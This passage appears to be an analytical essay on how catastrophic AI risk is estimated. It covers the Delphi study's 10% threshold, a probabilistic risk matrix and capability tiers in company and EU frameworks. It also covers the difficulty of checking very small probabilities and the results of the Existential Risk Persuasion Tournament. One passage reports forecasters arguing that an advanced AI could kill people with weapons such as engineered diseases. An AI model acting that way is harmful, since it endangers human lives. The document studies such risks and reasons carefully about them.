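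They defend the panel by arguing that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to trust specialists' ranking of the risks, but a weaker reason to trust their numerical estimates. An art lecture helped Stone and Opel's students make better distinctions, but they remained badly overconfident.

An average can also describe a view that few people hold. If 80% of experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 20% gave it 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent.

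The figures also do not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for it. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85%. But several of the risks could lead to the same disaster, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

They then argue that many systems of risk governance would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", which would probably trigger compulsory safety measures. They cite guidelines from two US agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. The Bureau's guidelines are about dams, which have a known owner and a known population downstream, and engineers can study earlier failures of similar dams. By contrast, the Delphi figures are opinions about broad categories of harm, and elsewhere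 the study calls 10% a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold.

The verdict also depends heavily on the type of catastrophe, because the label "catastrophic" covers both more than a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion. At a 10% chance, the expected death toll is at least 100,000, which hardly anyone would accept, while the expected financial loss is $10 billion over five years, less than some of these risks already cost in a single year.

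If the experts were thinking mainly of deaths, their conclusion could hold even if they greatly overestimated the probability of disaster. If the true chance of a disaster killing a million people were 0.1% rather than 10%, the expected toll would still be 1,000 deaths. Whether a society should tolerate that risk depends on how much it could reduce the risk and what benefits it would give up to do so. The study did not cover the cost or effectiveness of particular measures, and its brief description of "pragmatic mitigations" left experts free to imagine different policies.

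The 10% line also separates risks with similar estimates. With mitigations, five risks stay above the line, including inequality and unemployment (11%), while misalignment (9%) falls below it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across the line. A government should not treat these two risks differently because of a two-point gap between the average opinions of two different groups of experts.

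### A risk matrix with tenfold bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full matrix designed for AI. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident by tracing the sequences of failures that could lead to it. In the AI version, assessors use a spreadsheet to work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and the parts of society it could affect.

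For each item, the assessors describe how harm could come about and estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. For example, they might give a 50% chance that an AI system has a dangerous ability, a 20% chance that someone misuses it if so, and a 30% chance that the misuse causes a disaster. Multiplying these gives 3%. They then choose one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels, and the spreadsheet looks up a risk level from 0 to 9. This is part of the table, with severity measured in deaths:

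| Probability | 700 or more | 40,000 or more | 3.5 million or more | 500 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If the disaster with a 3% chance would kill 4 million people, its risk level is 8.

The design avoids several known faults of risk matrices. Each likelihood level has numerical limits and everyday examples, such as the chance of rolling a six, so assessors do not have to guess what "unlikely" means. The levels go down in tenfold steps to 1 in 100 million, whereas the British scale puts everything below 0.2% in one band. The top severity level starts at 500 million deaths, so the matrix can distinguish between disasters that all count as level 5 in the Delphi study.

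The lookup table also gives rare catastrophes more weight than multiplying the scores would. A 1-in-50-million chance of a billion deaths and a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths both mean 20 expected deaths, and the table gives both a risk level of 6. Multiplying their likelihood and severity scores would give 6 for the first and 21 for the second.

Range compression and rank reversal remain, because no table of bands can remove them. The severity bands get wider as harm grows, and the band that starts at 3.5 million deaths spans a more than 140-fold range. A 10.1% chance of 4 million deaths gets a rating of 9, while a 9.9% chance of 400 million deaths gets an 8. The lower-rated risk has nearly 100 times as many expected deaths.

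The likelihood scale has a gap too. The second-lowest level ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest starts at 1 in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance belongs to neither. For the worst disasters, rounding that chance up gives a risk level of 6, while rounding it down gives 0.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to prevent underestimates by taking the highest figure at several stages. Assessors make separate estimates and compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely. The team then uses the highest estimate that remains. The report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of items, along with the highest level overall. Averaging would instead let harmless scenarios lower the reported risk even when one scenario is dangerous.

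But the highest estimate also tends to have a large upward error. If five assessors are right on average and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will typically be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. If one standard deviation means a factor of ten, the result is nearly 15 times too high, which is more than one likelihood level. Averaging would have reduced this error. A deliberately cautious figure may be useful for choosing which risks to examine further, but an organisation should not compare it directly with another risk's average estimate.

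The highest level also doesn't reflect how many scenarios there are. One scenario with a 3% chance of 4 million deaths gets an 8, and ten such scenarios together also get an 8. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 26%, which would get a 9.

The main protection against these faults is the record that accompanies the rating. Assessors must write down their assumptions, evidence and calculations, and note how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. A second output shows how many scenarios fall in each combination of likelihood and severity. A reader can therefore trace a rating of 8 back to the 3%, the 4 million deaths and the reasons for both, if the organisation shares more than the report card.

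Wisakanto and colleagues defend bands by arguing that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. They accept that the ratings depend on judgement and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. When they described the spreadsheet, it was an early version in initial user testing. They report expert reviewers' comments but no experiment on whether different teams reach the same ratings. Some reviewers suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they start. Kelly and Mandel's results suggest that these exercises should cover probabilities as well as ranges.

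### Tiers of capability

AI companies and regulators also sort risks into levels, but these are often capability tiers, which describe what an AI model can do, rather than the likelihood bands of a risk matrix, which describe how probable a harm is over some period. A model may, for instance, be able to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack without human help, but that does not show how likely anyone is to use it for an attack or how much damage the attack would do.

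In the calculation above, a test that proved the system had the dangerous ability would raise the first probability from 50% to 100%, and the chance of disaster from 3% to 6%. If the developer then added safeguards that cut the chance of misuse from 20% to 1%, the chance of disaster would fall to 0.3%. But the model would stay in the same capability tier, because it could still do the same things.

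The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the statement by the code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page. Its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these companies have to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, then compare the results with measurable risk tiers that they set in advance.

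METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, offers companies a template for complying with the code. Its example of an unacceptable tier for cyber risk covers models that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. The template lists the probability of harm, its scale and a safety margin for uncertainty among the things a company should consider, but the example tier is defined by what a model can do and gives no probability. The code does not require companies to use METR's wording.

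A company that follows both steps literally could end up with a risk estimate and a limit that it cannot compare. An estimated 3% chance of a million deaths is neither above nor below "can carry out sophisticated attacks". To use the estimate, the company would need a limit in the same units, such as "no more than a 0.1% chance of a million deaths in five years", or an argument that links the ability to carry out such attacks to a probability of that many deaths.

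Company frameworks started with capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

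A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold with the required safeguards in place. The first condition reduces the edge effect in any system of levels, because a model just below a threshold does not automatically count as safe, but someone still has to judge what distance is sufficient.

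In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues criticised leading developers' frameworks for sorting complicated risks into a few coarse categories and lacking quantifiable thresholds to prevent loose interpretation. Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version, in force since July, has a chapter on risk reports and their external review, and covers the older safety levels in an appendix. A risk report can explain how likely a harm is and why, which a capability level alone cannot do.

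One advantage of capability tiers over probabilities of catastrophe is that companies can test for them. A company can check in a controlled environment whether a model completes a given cyberattack, before anyone is harmed. No comparable test can show that the chance of a disaster is 3% rather than 0.3%. However, the company still has to decide what level of ability should trigger stronger safeguards. That decision depends on how likely it thinks the ability is to lead to harm, and if it never writes the probability down, outsiders cannot tell whether it had 3% or 0.003% in mind.

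## Very small probabilities and events that have never happened

If a company did write down 0.003%, outsiders could dispute the figure but would have almost no way to check it, because events this unlikely hardly ever happen.

### How many cases a check would take

Suppose an expert gives the same small probability to *n* independent disasters, and none of them happens. If the true probability of each was *p*, the chance of seeing none was (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. If *p* were above 3/*n*, the chance of at least one disaster would have been more than 95%, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on *p*.

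An expert who says 0.1% therefore needs about 300 resolved cases, with no disasters, to show that the true rate is no higher than 1%. Showing that it is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a perfect forecaster would usually fail the second test, because if the events really happen 0.1% of the time, about three of the 3,000 will happen on average, and the chance of none is only 5%. A single disaster in *n* cases raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the expert would then need about 475 cases to rule out a rate above 1%.

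An organisation that makes ten five-year forecasts at a time would need 150 years to collect 300 cases. Ten forecasts about AI would also share many assumptions, so they would count as fewer than ten independent cases. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend forecasting tournaments against critics. They summarise these critics as arguing that it may take centuries to discover which forecasters of rare events are well calibrated.

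Checking forecasts before their deadline makes it even harder to judge an expert's calibration. A forecast that something will happen by 2036 can come true at any time before then, but it can't be proved wrong until 2036. If an expert gives 1% to each of 1,000 such events, about five may have happened by 2031. Those five will be the only forecasts that have resolved, so the expert will seem to have given 1% to events that always happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a simulated forecaster who knows every true probability, but whose forecasts looked miscalibrated until all the deadlines had passed. It proposes asking for probabilities across time instead of for a single deadline.

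### One catastrophe that does not happen

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. If humanity survives to 2100, their log scores will be −0.004 and −0.030, a difference of about 0.027. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.7% chance. It would take about 112 independent non-events of this kind to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Shorter-term forecasts have not settled the disagreement either. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

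The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to work on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on the others, for an average score of 0.125. Another predicts 5% for every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, about 0.1. For events that happen 0.1% of the time, perfect foresight would improve the score by only 0.001 per question over predicting the base rate.

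Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, would switch to the log score, because under it a forecaster can never recover from giving 0% to something that then happens. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament gave AI extinction a probability of zero. But no scoring rule can penalize forecasters for wrongly giving extinction a low probability, because nobody would be left to score them. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions forecasters who joked about betting low on such questions for this reason.

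Some scholars want a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of catastrophe more heavily than overestimates. Karger and colleagues disagree because such a rule would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate the risk. They would instead ask forecasters for honest probabilities and let policymakers decide which mistake is worse.

### Odds against percentages

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked members of the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first showed them ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's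 own medians for extinction from any cause, which appear here beside the public's:

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, in percentages | Experts, in percentages | Public, in percentages | Public, in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's second estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower than its first. Taken literally, the first means that extinction by AI is 6,000 times as likely as death by lightning, and the second means that it is one-hundredth as likely. People are unlikely to have held either opinion firmly. Most probably had no number in mind and took one from the scale they were shown.

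The survey cannot show what caused the change, because the organisers changed both the answer format and the examples. People may pick a whole number from 1 to 99 when asked for a percentage, and may write a very large X when shown examples in the millions. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested testing the two effects separately, by showing one group the lightning example as 0.0003% and giving another group odds with only familiar examples, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. The survey also does not show which answer is closer to the truth.

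Research on how people read risks offers a partial explanation. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less likely or risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds, though this effect alone seems far too weak to produce a factor of 600,000. According to the same guide, frequencies are more useful than percentages below 1%, but "1 in X" figures with different denominators should not be used for comparisons. An organisation could instead write "0.1%, or 10 in 10,000" beside "0.01%, or 1 in 10,000".

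One of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites the result as an extreme example of how wording can change answers, and also found substantial wording effects among its own respondents. The experiment would be cheap to repeat with experts. Any organisation that has collected a 3% estimate from its specialists could ask half of them again for an answer in odds.

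### Which way the errors run

People may overstate small probabilities once someone asks about them. Karger and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 research as showing that people give too much weight to tiny probabilities that a question brings to mind, and otherwise underweight or ignore them. A manager who has never considered an AI disaster may act as if the chance were zero, then say 5% after a workshop on it. But Kahneman and Tversky studied choices between gambles with stated probabilities, so their results are only indirect evidence about how people estimate unknown ones. In the Good Judgment Project, many people made the opposite mistake and answered 0% for events that sometimes happened.

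Splitting a risk into parts can also change the overall estimate. People often give a set of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts separately. An expert who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 3% might give 1% each to five separate ways it could happen, which makes 5% if no two can happen together. Splitting a disaster into successive steps tends to lower the estimate instead. Joseph Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each additional step lowers the product.

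Extremely low estimates have another weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined using safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

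Suppose someone has an argument that the chance of extinction by AI is 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of extinction if it is, that possibility alone contributes a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, which is 300 times the original estimate. Someone still has to judge the 1% and the 0.1%, but the calculation shows how sure of an argument one has to be before relying on such a tiny result.

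### Ways of asking and scoring

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to study these problems. One method is based on perception experiments in which people compare two things instead of measuring one. An expert says whether an AI disaster is more or less likely than a known rare event, such as death by lightning. A reader suggested starting with the order of magnitude, so that the expert chooses between "1 in 10 to 1 in 100", "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000" and so on before narrowing the answer. Both methods make very small probabilities easier to estimate, though the choice of comparison could influence the expert's answer.

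The plan also included simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities. A computer can run a simulated world 3,000 times in an afternoon, which could solve the shortage of cases. Karger and colleagues had already proposed using simulations to give people practice with probabilities below 1%. But they conceded that, according to a century of research, training in one subject transfers poorly to others. A forecaster who learns to tell 0.1% from 0.01% in a simulated epidemic may still know nothing about how AI systems fail.

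No results from the plan seem to be public. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He said the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters, which happen often enough to check the forecasts against. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses from AI ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. If losses of a thousand lives turn out to be more common than forecast, the estimates for larger disasters probably need to rise too. How much they should rise depends on how quickly disasters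 are assumed to become less likely as they get larger. There are six tenfold steps from a thousand deaths to a billion. If each step makes a disaster one-tenth as likely, the largest is a millionth as likely as the smallest. If each step makes it one-fifth as likely, the largest is about 1/15,600 as likely as the smallest, which is 64 times the first figure.

Karger and colleagues place most hope in "reciprocal scoring", which gives forecasters feedback in days. Researchers randomly assign people with good forecasting records to two teams, ask both about a distant risk, and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. If each team expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy should be to do the same. But if both teams share a mistaken belief, a forecaster who spots the mistake will score better by repeating it.

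Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well may understand the opposing arguments better, which would favour the lower estimates.

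Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. The superforecasters' median was 1%, so someone who estimates 0.4% and expects everyone to agree misses it by 0.6 percentage points, while someone who estimates 7% and expects the same misses it by 6. The first person scores better without understanding anyone's arguments. Karger and colleagues would trust such scores only where they have also proved useful in other ways, for example in forecasting events that researchers can check.

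### What lower confidence does to a small estimate

Kelly and Mandel found that Hubbard's course seemed mainly to lower analysts' confidence. They did not test very small probabilities, but the same effect would probably raise them. An expert who gives a disaster a 1% chance is 99% confident that it will not happen. If that confidence falls towards 50%, the estimated chance of the disaster rises from 1% towards 50%.

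How much the estimated probability of an unlikely event rises depends on how people lose confidence. They might lower their confidence in every answer by the same number of percentage points, or they might shrink the odds. For example, if an expert raises the odds against an event to the power of 0.8, 99 to 1 becomes about 39 to 1.

| Original estimate | After losing 4 points of confidence | After shrinking the odds |
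|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 25% |
| 3% | 7% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.01% | 0.06% |

Shrinking the odds toward even can multiply a very small estimate many times over, while hardly changing an estimate of 20%. This would help an expert who is too sure that nothing will go wrong. If events the expert rates at 0.1% happen 1% of the time, the adjustment raises the estimate to 0.4%, which is closer to the true rate. It would also help people who answer 0% or trust a single argument too much.

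But if those events happen only 0.01% of the time, the same training turns an estimate that was ten times too high into one that is 40 times too high. If using percentages already leads people to overstate tiny risks, the training would add to that error. Training that lowers confidence by a fixed number of percentage points is worse still, because 0.1% and 0.01% both become about 4%. An organisation can then no longer see that one risk is ten times the other, and might spend heavily on precautions against both. Above 50%, training lowers the estimate instead. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 95% chance would come down to about 91% if the odds shrank in the same way as in the first example.

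A trainer needs to know whether an expert's estimates are too high or too low, and very rare events produce too few outcomes to tell. Tetlock and colleagues, who helped develop the Good Judgment Project's training, expect its benefit to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears.

### Whether to state a number at all

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. People in the field call such a figure a "P(doom)", for probability of doom. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" that looks scientific but rests on the speaker's reputation. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special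 knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about AI extinction more credible than anyone else's. She also argues that averaging many baseless estimates produces another baseless estimate.

Harford objects that even an accurate number may be of little help. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never considered that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a P(doom) contains no information about how a disaster would happen or what might prevent it.

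Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and his colleagues reject tournament-style forecasting for such risks and favour precaution wherever harm could spread through a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues reply that precaution still requires probabilities. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, but deciding which ones means judging how likely the harm is. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

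Tetlock and colleagues give hypothetical figures for ordinary political questions, where events are far from rare. If policymakers insisted on catching 99% of real threats, typical forecasters would raise false alarms in 96% of harmless cases and superforecasters in 90%. These figures suggest that skill helps only a little when policymakers will tolerate almost no missed threats, so someone has to choose how many false alarms to accept.

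Karger says in his interview with Rodriguez that people at US congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision makers have to use whatever rough probabilities they can get. Carlsmith gives his own numbers mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it harder for others to disagree with him productively.

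Shendruk is right that a P(doom) is not a measurement, and the survey of college graduates shows how unstable such a number can be. But withholding the number would not make the estimate more stable. Her stronger point is that a percentage given alone seems more authoritative than it is, which is a reason to publish it with its range, the reasons for it and the wording of the question. Karger concedes that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful in real decisions than that weather forecasts are.

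Often a decision depends only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $10 trillion. On expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance is above 0.02%, because half of 0.02% of $10 trillion is $1 billion. A minister who refuses to buy it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has given a figure. An expert who says 3% and one who says 0.1% would both recommend the safeguard, so they do not have to settle their disagreement first.

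## How experts and skilled forecasters have done on questions about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt so far to have people with very different estimates of the chance of an AI disaster persuade each other. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They refined their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win money for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

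Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000). The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% for extinction by AI before 2100 and 2.13% for an AI disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' medians were 3% and 12%.

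### Why the debate changed few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), by the tournament's organisers, reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. The organisers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because no result would embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This pattern fits the organisers' explanation, but people can also have good reasons to agree about 2025 and disagree about 2100.

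One such reason could be disagreement about whether very advanced AI will exist at all. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, or would transform the economy as much as if it could. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the gap therefore came from disagreement about what such an AI would do, which base rates cannot settle. Sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would be very difficult and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants listed possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

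The format may have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies and trying to discuss complicated subjects in written threads. One commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The median answer from 29 such experts is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

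The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

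The superforecasters and experts in the original tournament nevertheless both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only once, when they divided $50 billion from scratch in the survey after the tournament.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

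| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only about three. If they had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

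In the same questionnaire, both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their field rather than knowledge of it.

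Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

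Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a participant from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. An organisation that asks only one specialist about AI misses a large improvement in accuracy that is easy to get.

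### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The organisers had hoped that the short-term questions would show whom to believe about the long term, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero. The results therefore gave little reason to trust people who gave low chances of extinction over those who gave high ones, or the reverse.

This is good evidence against a strong link between forecasting skill and worry about AI. Neither the sceptics nor the worried experts are mainly poor forecasters, so neither group can dismiss the other because of its general record.

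The study could easily have missed a moderate link. Even if the calculation included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.15. For the 29 AI experts alone, the range is about −0.37 to 0.37. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If half the variation in scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14.

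The test also measured accuracy across every subject, from nuclear weapons to carbon capture. Skill at forecasting AI might be more relevant to AI catastrophe, but the four benchmark results are too few and too closely connected to measure that skill for each person. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even with a correlation of zero, one of the two estimates, 0.38% or 3%, may be much nearer the truth than the other.

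### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI appears to have solved one as early as September 2026.

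The panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

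These figures depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the experts' median estimate for 2050 is 1%. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median is 5%. Suppose an expert uses these medians, considers only these two scenarios and gives the second a 25% chance. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. If the second scenario's chance were 75%, the overall chance would be 4%. An expert who underestimates AI progress can therefore underestimate the risk, even if they judge the danger within each scenario correctly.

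The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* asked 46 specialists in biology to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology test.

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031, which allows an early test of the forecast. The result would be only weak evidence about disasters that are millions of times deadlier.

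### Who foresaw recent progress

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined the expert panel in August 2025 and scored himself too, although he was already expecting faster progress than most of its members:

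| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

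Expertise in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results. Many of the measures also rise together, so the failed forecasts are not all independent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A catastrophe would also be a real-world effect, so it could lag behind benchmark results in the same way.

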